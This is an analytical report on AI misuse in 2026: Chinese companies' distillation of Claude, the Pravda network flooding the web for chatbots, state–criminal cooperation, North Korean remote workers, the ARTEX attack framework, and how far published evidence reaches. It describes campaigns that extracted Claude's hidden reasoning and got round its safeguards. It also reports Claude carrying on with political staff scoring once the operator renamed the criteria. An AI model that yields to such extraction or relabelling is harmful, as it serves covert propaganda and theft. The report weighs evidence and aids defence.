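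| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | – | – |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies by their totals. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The figure for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

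The totals also don't measure how many of Claude's answers went into other models. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it may have used others only to answer customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training software.

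The totals could also be too low. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and a count of SenseTime's own requests wouldn't include those. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect the service's users' exchanges with American models. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's own.

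The forwarded requests exposed data from the Chinese companies' customers. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they uploaded surveillance data about one person, drawn from a network of hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. The users presumably didn't mean to share this data with an American company.

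Some of the campaigns had to defeat technical protections. Anthropic says an unnamed laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to recover full reasoning that Claude had returned only in a protected form. Anthropic has since added new defences.

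Safeguards seem to have stopped one effort. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its employees chose specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models.

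### How much did the copying help?

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models. In its own experiments, Anthropic also found that distillation could bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It is particularly concerned that a student model, which doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, can acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if few of the exchanges concern those subjects, because it learns general reasoning.

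The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go further, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The number of exchanges isn't enough to establish that, because a model's quality also depends on its design, its other training data and the computing power used. Establishing it would require a comparison with the same model trained without the copied answers, and that comparison is missing, as it is for uplift.

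The advisory also has a problem with its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, after that period and long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but the period would still be wrong. The error doesn't undermine the finding that DeepSeek distilled American models, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's lists of which model copied which.

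Outside researchers have been sceptical too. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw a lack of evidence that Moonshot had built its new model by distillation, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. They commented in July, before Anthropic and the US agencies published their September findings. A model can also have both real innovations and copied training data.

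### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice?

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three named in February had responded publicly by the time it published, and The Next Web got no reply from the six named in the advisory. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on their behalf in July, saying in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing. It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. After the advisory, the Chinese government accused the United States of politicising "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation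 allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

The argument about timing is weak if MiniMax could redirect its campaign to a new model within a day. The comparison with American companies is more serious, but many Chinese models are open-weight and have licences that allow this use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid it. And if distillation is as common as the ministry says, Chinese companies very likely do it too.

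*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was a widely adopted technique. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

American critics have accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because it trained Claude on other people's work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded millions of books (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic answered that distillation is legitimate when it follows the rules. The criticism is about whether Anthropic deserves sympathy and doesn't bear on whether the campaigns happened.

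Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in a February post that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, which strengthens the case for those limits. But OpenAI and the White House have made similar accusations. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood said OpenAI had sent the committee a memo in February accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation. A White House memo, quoted by Lawfare, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China. These accusers share some of Anthropic's interests, but they also have access to evidence that Anthropic doesn't.

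People also disagree about whether distillation is an "attack". Security specialists usually ask whether an act threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning whether it exposes secrets, changes something it shouldn't, or stops the system from working. Google says distillation doesn't typically threaten any of these for users. It still calls distillation an attack and a form of intellectual property theft, but also a violation of its terms of service, which sounds more like a breach of contract.

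Whether distillation is an attack depends largely on what the distiller did. A company that pays for an account in its own name and trains a model on the answers has broken a contract. If it opens thousands of accounts under false names, or uses stolen cards or API keys, it is involved in fraud or theft, whatever it asks the model. Extracting reasoning that the provider has deliberately hidden threatens confidentiality and works much like a jailbreak. Anthropic reports all of this conduct, so "attack" is a reasonable word for the campaigns that relied on stolen keys or defeated its protections, but a poor one for distillation in general.

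Large campaigns also aren't necessarily coordinated between companies. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, but Anthropic takes this as a sign that the companies used the same proxy services. The Next Web points out that the Chinese government's likely awareness of the campaigns doesn't mean it directed them.

### Flooding the web for chatbots to read

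The best-known claim about flooding concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and counted 193 sites. They mostly republished material from Russian state media and pro-Russian social media accounts. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, later estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites had few human readers, so the group suggested that they might be meant for the programs that collect text for AI models.

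False articles could reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A company might include them in the text it uses to train a model, and the effect could then last until the company trains a new one. Or the chatbot might find them when it searches the web for an answer, which the company can prevent by blocking the sites.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put them to ten leading chatbots. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. This produced 450 answers:

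| Result | Share of the 450 answers |
|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% |
| Corrected the claim | 48.2% |
| Gave no information on it | 18.2% |

The test shows that chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda, but it doesn't show that the Pravda network is the cause. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had published, and other sites and social media accounts had often spread them too. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article containing one. Some of the other false answers may have come from Pravda without a link, but a chatbot might also have learned the claim elsewhere or accepted what the question assumed. The overall rate is also a poor guide to what ordinary users see, because two thirds of the prompts were leading or openly malicious.

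Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review published in August 2025. They put 13 questions to four chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Most of these references came in answers to questions on topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers conclude that these gaps, which they call data voids, explain the results better than deliberate manipulation of the models does.

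The two studies used different questions and chatbots, so the 33.6% and 5% figures could both be right. NewsGuard tested how chatbots handle the most difficult false claims, and both results fit the idea that chatbots do worst on obscure subjects.

A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, though. If a chatbot repeats a false claim because a Pravda article is the only source it can find, the article did change the answer. But the void explanation casts doubt on how much flooding matters. One article might have had the same effect as a thousand, and on a well-covered subject even a thousand might have had none. A better test would compare claims the network pushed heavily with similar claims it hardly mentioned.

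The evidence that the publishing was coordinated is much better. Nearly 200 sites that share infrastructure and republish the same material are very unlikely to be independent. But coordination doesn't show that the operators built the network to influence AI. They may have wanted to appear in search results, supply links for social media, or impress a sponsor with the number of articles. NewsGuard cites a remark from January 2025 by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but Dougan isn't known to run the Pravda sites.

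Distillation gives stronger evidence of organised campaigns against AI systems than Pravda does. Sending a model 12,000 different requests for its hidden reasoning is deliberate, and the provider can see the requests, the accounts and often signs of who was behind them. With Pravda, researchers can see the articles but have to guess at their purpose and effect. Even so, the distillation evidence mostly shows each company running its own campaign, with help from proxy services and data vendors, and doesn't show the companies planning together.

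## Do states and criminals work together?

States and criminals sometimes work together, and North Korea's remote workers are the best-documented example that involves AI. But investigators can't conclude that a spy and a thief are working together just because they use the same server, program or AI model. Similarly, some of the Chinese companies that copied Claude used the same proxy services, but that doesn't mean they planned anything together. Many similarities between AI-assisted attacks can be explained more simply by the fact that anyone can download the same tools.

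### Four relationships that can look the same

Actors share a command when they follow one plan, whether a superior sets it or partners agree on it. In a paid relationship, one actor does a specific job for another and may know little about the wider plan. In a market, strangers sell the same service to anyone who pays. Actors can also use the same tools without any contact with each other.

| Relationship | Evidence for it | What people could mistake for it |
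|---|---|---|
| Shared command | Orders from the same superior, or messages in which partners agree on targets and divide up the work | Separate actors who choose similar targets because they have similar interests |
| Paid relationship | A contract or payment for a particular job, with instructions from the customer | A volunteer or thief whose work happens to suit a government |
| Market | Advertisements, standard prices and many unrelated customers | A seller who advertises openly but also takes private orders |
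| Independent use | A public source for the tool, and no messages, payments or private servers in common | Partners whose messages investigators haven't found |

Actors are coordinating if they take orders from the same command, or if one hires the other and both know what the job is for. The buyer and seller of a stolen API key are usually not coordinating.

A shared server is good evidence of a connection only if outsiders can't use it. Europol describes criminals who rent servers through several layers of sub-leasing and hide their traffic behind hijacked home devices. The flaw that let one intruder into a device often remains, so another can take over the same device later. Two attacks from the same home internet address may therefore be unrelated.

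Shared code has the same weakness. The ransomware group DragonForce built its software partly from the leaked code of two older gangs, Conti and LockBit, so resembling Conti's code doesn't show that the group knows anyone from Conti. Europol has better evidence of a tie between Conti and another gang, Akira. Their code overlaps, and their affiliates also used some of the same cryptocurrency addresses, which strangers have little reason to share.

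Messages are usually the best evidence because they can show who gave orders and who knew what. Investigators get them from seized computers, from leaks such as the one that exposed the BlackBasta gang's internal chats in 2025, and now sometimes from AI companies.

### Criminals who plan together

The clearest case of criminals coordinating an AI-assisted attack is still the mass break-in that Google described in May 2026, which was planned through a flaw in an administration tool. Google says the criminals were "partnering to plan" it, which goes beyond one group buying software from another, but it doesn't name the groups or explain how it learned of the partnership. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

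The flaw let an attacker skip the second login check, but the attacker still needed a valid password. That may be one reason the criminals had partners, since one group could supply stolen passwords and another could supply a way past the second check. Google doesn't say how they divided the work.

Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the code that exploited it. The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weak evidence that a model found the flaw, so Google also cites the type of flaw.

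Security researchers have long looked for flaws with automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input and watch for crashes, and static analysis tools, which search the code for patterns known to be dangerous. Neither was likely to find this flaw, because the program was doing what its developer had written. The developer had included an exception under which the program trusted a user without the second check. To spot the problem, someone had to understand what the check was for and notice that the exception defeated it. Google says advanced models are increasingly good at this.

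People can also find such flaws by reading code, so a person may have found this one and then asked a model to write the script. But Google expresses the same confidence in both conclusions.

There is also no sign that AI brought the groups together. TeamPCP needed ransomware partners to make money from its stolen keys, and criminals were specialising and forming partnerships long before they had language models.

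Public announcements of alliances are weaker evidence. In September 2025, a dark web announcement declared a coalition of three ransomware groups, DragonForce, LockBit and Qilin. These groups compete for affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom, so an announcement may be little more than advertising. LockBit had particular reason to want impressive allies, because its activity had dwindled after a police operation and a leak of its data.

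Ransomware groups also fall along a range from open market to partnership. Europol says some services let almost anyone sign up, and LockBit charges about $500 for access to its latest version. Other groups recruit only affiliates they trust, and closed groups consist of people who have probably worked together for years. Some services now offer AI features to attract affiliates, so two attackers who use the same feature may share only a supplier.

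### Hired help for states

Governments also get help from outside companies and individuals. Anthropic says commercial influence firms give customers plausible deniability and serve those who can't or don't want to run influence operations themselves. An AI provider can see such a firm's prompts but often can't tell who is paying the firm, as with LKM Company's fake news sites.

The evidence was much better in the case of the pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, had Claude write job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria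 neutral names and carried on.

This operation's local staff worked for pay, under contracts that made the political purpose fairly plain. The operator worked with Russian state media and, according to Anthropic, with Politology, Wagner's reported successor. Anthropic cites an assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023, and concludes that the Russian state directed the operation. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian activity in Africa, supplied the original tip and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

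AI can also let people follow the same organiser's instructions without being in contact with each other. In some of the influence operations Anthropic found, the organisers kept instructions, banned words and approved sources in shared files, and the people producing the content didn't need to know each other. An investigator who found no messages between two of these people could wrongly conclude that they were working independently. Their prompts would be much better evidence, because identical instructions would point to a common organiser as long as the instructions weren't public.

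For technical work, the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform had an obvious government customer. Nobody has publicly identified one for the Changsha group.

### Criminals as proxies

Europol reports a closer connection between states and ordinary criminals. It defines a "hybrid threat" as hostile activity, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, that a state or its helpers use to destabilise another country. According to its 2026 assessment, the actors behind these threats use criminal networks to break into systems, steal data, spread ransomware and flood websites with traffic until they stop working. Some criminals don't know whom they are helping, while others help in return for protection from prosecution or because they are forced to.

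These arrangements fall under different headings in the table. A gang that attacks a chosen target in return for protection has something close to a paid relationship, though it isn't paid in money. A gang that sells access to a company without knowing the buyer is a state is trading in a market, where Europol describes such buyers as "customers among other customers".

Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of “Shadow Alliance” Between States and Criminals* quotes Europol as saying that states work with criminals because they can deny involvement and because it may be cheaper to use criminals who already have infrastructure and a global reach. The criminals get money or a safe place to live.

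Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), the assessment that the magazine describes, says money is still these networks' main motive but that their actions serve geopolitical interests "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" could include a gang that extorts a European hospital purely for money and happens to please a hostile government it has never spoken to. Counting such cases as cooperation would make cooperation look more common than it is.

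It can be hard to tell whether a state directs a group, as with the pro-Russian network NoName057(16). The network has a core group in Russia and followers in other countries, many of whom need little technical skill to join its attacks on websites. An operation involving 19 countries disrupted more than 100 servers in July 2025, but the network soon recovered. Europol says such attacks are often state-sponsored, but its account of the network doesn't identify anyone in the Russian government who gave it orders, and the followers could be taking part out of conviction.

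Europol discusses AI separately from proxies, mainly as a way for criminals to work faster and reach more victims. Its discussion of proxies gives no example of a state that hired criminals for their AI skills or shared an AI tool with them. Riehle, in *IOCTA 2026*, summarises the agency's forecast that collaboration between state-linked actors and criminals may intensify, but this forecast doesn't depend on AI.

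AI might give states less reason to use criminals. If a few officers with AI agents can do work that once required a gang's skills and staff, states will gain less from outsourcing it. But a state that mainly wants deniability would still need someone else to blame.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea runs its own fraud, so it doesn't need to hire a criminal gang. It deploys IT workers who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, and it reportedly keeps most of their wages. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025), titled after the company's name for one group of these workers, reports that the workers have used AI since 2024 to make their operations larger and more sophisticated.

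AI helps at each stage of getting hired. UNITED24 Media's *North Korea is using AI to sneak fake IT workers into Western companies* describes how the workers generate lists of names that suit a supposed nationality, with matching email addresses. They also analyse job advertisements for the required skills and tailor their CVs to each one. They use the app Face Swap to put their faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews, according to ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone?*

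The deception is sometimes careless. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, cites an FBI warning that these workers have used AI to change their faces during video interviews, but have also reused phone numbers and email addresses for several invented applicants. A simple search for an applicant's contact details might therefore expose someone who looked convincing on video.

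Once hired, the workers use AI to write emails, translate internal messages and produce code. This can be hard to notice because their colleagues may do the same. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) says AI lets the workers misuse legitimate access on a large scale, for long periods and at low cost. CyberScoop reports that the groups are using AI to get workers hired for longer. Microsoft had seen some attackers begin to experiment with agents, but not yet at scale.

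Estimates of the income vary. Skadden cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year, with workers active in more than 40 countries. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, puts the 2024 total at nearly $800 million and says the money helps pay for weapons of mass destruction.

None of these figures measures how much AI contributed. The Treasury's announcement doesn't mention AI, and it refers to a May 2022 US government warning about the workers, issued six months before ChatGPT came out, so the scheme was already working without chatbots. AI may have helped it grow since then, but the demand for remote staff has also changed.

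Court cases involve much smaller sums. In April 2026, two Americans were sentenced for running "laptop farms", where they kept employers' laptops so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The U.S. Justice Department says in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* that the scheme used at least 80 stolen identities, reached more than 100 American companies and brought in over $5 million.

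Four other Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker had pleaded guilty by November 2025, according to *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*. NE Herald's *North Korea's high-tech crime ring busted* reports that their schemes affected more than 136 companies and earned over $2.2 million. Together, the schemes in these prosecutions brought in a little over $7 million, less than 1% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. The prosecutions prove that the fraud exists and show how it works, but they don't establish its total size.

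The North Korean worker cases also provide evidence of a connection, which many AI cases lack. The workers and the state are in the same chain of command. For example, the Treasury identifies a North Korean company, Amnokgang, that manages groups of workers abroad. Helpers in other countries are paid by them or do business with them. One Vietnamese businessman allegedly converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Such payments show a connection, but not always that the helper knew what the money was for.

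The money also connects the remote workers to North Korea's hackers. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* names eight people and two organisations that the department says laundered funds from North Korean schemes, including cybercrime and IT worker fraud. Sharing bankers is much better evidence that the workers and hackers belong to the same organisation than using the same AI tools would be.

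AI can replace only some of the helpers. A worker who can change their face and voice may no longer need a stand-in for the interview, but somebody still has to receive the laptop at an American address and turn the wages into money that North Korea can use.

### Why unrelated attackers look alike

When spies and criminals start to use the same methods, they may have downloaded the same program rather than learned from each other. PentAGI, for example, is a public framework that lets AI agents plan and carry out attacks with ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic says such frameworks provide much of what the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 had to build for itself in 2025. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies and the hacktivist with 42 targets both used public frameworks of this kind.

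Anthropic nevertheless says its hacking cases "shared no connection". It was well placed to notice one because it could compare the accounts, prompts and servers involved. But it couldn't see what these actors said to each other elsewhere or did with other companies' models, so the statement is best read as a report that it found no connection. The statement also covers only connections between cases, because Anthropic treats the ShinyHunters affiliates as part of one operation.

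Google describes a suspected Chinese group that used two other public frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. Attackers can also share knowledge through public tools. Google saw some attackers experiment with a public add-on for Claude Code that draws on more than 85,000 real software flaws, which a Chinese bug bounty platform collected between 2010 and 2016. Two attackers who don't know each other may start looking for the same kinds of flaws in the same kinds of programs if they both install it.

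ARTEX has spread furthest. Its developer, whom the press has identified as a Chinese security engineer, released it on GitHub in the summer of 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents turn it into commands. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The developer said ARTEX was for authorised security tests.

Attackers soon adopted Artex. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says "a variety of malicious cyber actors" have used it since at least August. Thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and an attack on a cloud backup service gave intruders access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, says the tool's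 users include criminals and states.

The developer denied responsibility for these crimes and removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. An English translation appeared the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that between 1 June and 24 November, researchers found 8,427 control pages, or consoles, that ARTEX users had left open to the internet. The researchers could recognise them because every version displays the same small browser icon. 90% of the consoles first appeared after the removal. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

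The count shows that removing the original didn't stop ARTEX from spreading. The Hacker News' comment that "the opposite happened" might suggest that the removal made it spread faster, but the count doesn't establish that, because news of the attacks and the English translation could have attracted users even if the original had stayed online.

An exposed console shows that somebody installed ARTEX and left its control page reachable, but not that they attacked anyone or that an attack would have been illegal. The Hacker News reports that many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional security testers. The consoles are also counted by internet address, so one that moves to another server counts twice. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for no more than about eight days, which could mean that people tried ARTEX and lost interest, or that attackers kept changing servers.

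The total could also be too low, because the count misses consoles behind firewalls, where a careful attacker would probably put them. The FBI reported more than 1,600 exposed consoles in early November, while the longer count found about 4,200 online in its last week. The number may have grown that fast, or the researchers may have searched in different ways.

The consoles' language and the choice of model are both poor clues to nationality. About 80% of the consoles with a readable title were in Chinese, but the original program is in Chinese, and its users may speak another language. The FBI says attackers mostly connect ARTEX to Chinese models, especially cheap versions of DeepSeek, because these are capable and don't seem to refuse requests that users present as security tests. An attacker from any country could choose DeepSeek for those reasons.

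John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that it is safe to assume every threat actor now uses AI in some way. If so, AI use no longer helps tell attackers apart or connect them. An investigator who finds traces of ARTEX at both a bank and a foreign ministry would need something less common to link the two attacks, such as a private server, a payment or a list of stolen passwords that only one group had.

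## How much can the published evidence show?

Outsiders rarely see the messages, payments and servers that could link one attacker to another. They mostly read summaries by companies that chose the cases, hold the evidence and sell AI or security products. These summaries are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but much weaker evidence of how common the misuse is, whether it is growing, or whether anything has gone undetected.

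### Which cases companies publish

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report. It writes that AI carried out or directed the work in a majority of the hacking operations it describes, but most hackers who misuse Claude may not work this way. An agent that breaks into dozens of companies is more notable than a person who wants help with a phishing email, so Anthropic would be more likely to write about the agent.

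Selection matters much less when the claim is only that something is possible. One case, such as the hacktivist with 42 targets, is enough to show that. But even a hundred such cases wouldn't show what share of offenders can do the same, unless readers also knew how many tried and failed.

### What a provider can't see

A provider's records stop when the user switches to another company's model. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers added a fallback that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. From Claude's records alone, such a request looks like one the safeguards stopped. Anthropic probably learned of the fallback because the developers used Claude to write much of the code.

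The platform also reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, meaning the service doesn't keep the text of requests and answers. Companies with confidential data have good reasons to want this, but it leaves investigators little to examine.

Providers can partly make up for these gaps by warning each other. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda campaign after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender. Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in the September report, which suggests that its own detection misses some operations.

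Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe an influence operation after its material is published. An Istanbul company used Claude to build an election manipulation platform with about a thousand fake accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform's dashboard showed engagement in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic couldn't verify these figures, and a company that sells influence has a reason to inflate them.

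Investigators can search for the published material. Anthropic matched one text from a Russian state-media operation to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, though that is the reach of a single post, not the whole operation. AI providers can also sometimes see the planning before anything appears online, which gives them an advantage over social media companies.

The largest gap in the published evidence is the use of models that run on an offender's own computers. Anthropic describes a Chinese military researcher who built software for choosing air defence targets and ran a private model alongside Claude. Anthropic knew about the private model only because the researcher also used Claude. Someone who used only a private model would not appear in any provider's report.

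Evidence from attackers' machines can fill some of this gap. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. The servers held the AI messages, stolen passwords and 46 versions of the program that locks victims' files. This evidence isn't limited to cases chosen by an AI company, but like the prompt logs that Biasini and colleagues collected, it depends on offenders' mistakes. A careful offender with a private model would probably be missing from all of these sources.

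### Who can check the findings

Sometimes even the organisations closest to an incident can't establish what happened. In May 2026, researchers linked many malicious packages on RubyGems, a public code library, to OpenAI agents. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages and stopped accepting new users for four days. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI confirmed that someone had used its platform but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems couldn't confirm that AI had written the packages. To settle the question, they would have had to compare OpenAI's records of the model's activity with RubyGems' records of the packages.

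A victim's evidence can be even weaker. An attacker broke into 56 customer projects at the German web host Mittwald through a connector for AI assistants. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but David (2026) points out in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that the only evidence Mittwald has offered is the timing in its logs. Very fast activity suggests automation, but that could be an ordinary script rather than an AI tool.

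Publishers can answer some of these doubts by releasing indicators of compromise, which critics found missing from Anthropic's November 2025 report. AIAIAI.FYI's *FBI lists 102 IP addresses tied to AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes a recent release by a government. Any organisation can search its logs for those addresses to check whether the same attackers visited. A match wouldn't show who the attackers were or that they used AI, because an IP address identifies only a computer.

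Independent investigations are better evidence. Anthropic attributed a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf to S2T, or to someone working for it. S2T appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product in February 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The journalists' account makes Anthropic's more believable because they worked from different evidence three years earlier. It doesn't confirm every detail, and Anthropic couldn't confirm that the later stages the journalists described had taken place.

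### Who gains from the claims

*AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. That may be right, but CrowdStrike's customers and detection methods also change from year to year. Like other security companies, it also sells protection against the attacks it counts, so it benefits if readers are alarmed.

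Some vendors' statistics are much weaker than they look. Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, states that 35.3% of "all documented AI security incidents" involve technology companies and that 70.6% involve generative AI. According to a press release published by CIO Influence, Adversa's report contains 17 case studies. The percentages equal 6 and 12 out of 17, so they almost certainly describe 17 cases that Adversa picked. One more case about a technology company would have raised the first figure to 38.9%.

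An AI company's interests are more mixed. A report that Claude can run a spying campaign and that Anthropic stopped it advertises both Claude's capability and Anthropic's safeguards, but it could also frighten customers or invite regulation. Admissions that hurt the publisher therefore deserve more trust. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that Claude stayed in character while users of fraudulent dating apps disclosed serious illness, or that the company's safeguards failed in some of the Chinese surveillance cases.

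A commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that a claim is false. The companies that profit from security also examine the most break-ins, so ignoring them would leave very little to study.

### A ledger of 289 incidents

A public ledger called *AI Hacking Incidents* shows how these limits affect statistics. Miessler (2026) says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he built it to find out how much attackers really use AI. On 17 November 2026, it listed 289 incidents since January 2023, all from published reports. Miessler warns that he has certainly missed some incidents and got others wrong.

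Each incident has one of three grades:

| Grade | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and has evidence such as recovered prompts or malware that calls a model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
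| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim | 33 |

"Confirmed" means somebody in a good position to know has said the attacker used AI. It doesn't mean anyone else has checked, or that investigators know who the attacker was. Of the 289 incidents in the ledger, only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and the other 31 are recorded only from an incident database. Even if all 57 were in the confirmed group, 89 other confirmed incidents would have no second independent publisher.

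The ledger also covers more than break-ins. Its first entry, from April 2023, is a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and it includes failed attempts to impersonate company executives. Miessler had good reason to include these attacks, since they use AI, but the total doesn't show how many companies hackers have broken into.

The number of reported incidents rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026, with more than six weeks of 2026 left. But this number depends on both how many attacks occur and what share of them someone notices, recognises as AI-assisted and writes about. If attacks rose by 30% and that share rose by 70%, the number of reports would be 1.3 × 1.7 ≈ 2.2 times as large, which matches the increase from 80 to 177. A larger rise in attacks and a smaller rise in the share reported could produce the same total.

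Reporting has probably increased, because many more companies now look for AI use and some publish many cases at once. The ledger lists the five state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft described on one day in February 2024 as five separate incidents, almost a fifth of that year's total. Older reports may also have been harder to find when Miessler built the ledger in autumn 2026.

Other things could make the recent figures too low. Investigators often publish months after an attack, so some attacks from 2026 will appear later. If nearly every attacker uses AI, investigators may also stop mentioning it. The spread of ARTEX is separate evidence that more people can now carry out such attacks. The number of attacks has therefore probably grown too, but the ledger can't show by how much.

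The ledger's figures on autonomy are more informative. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 incidents, did part of the work in 67, and only assisted a person in the other 197. The first two groups together made up none of the incidents in 2024, 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. More reporting overall wouldn't change these shares, because it would add incidents of every kind. Publishers' interest in agents could still explain part of the rise, since an attack by an agent makes a better story than a phishing email that a chatbot corrected.

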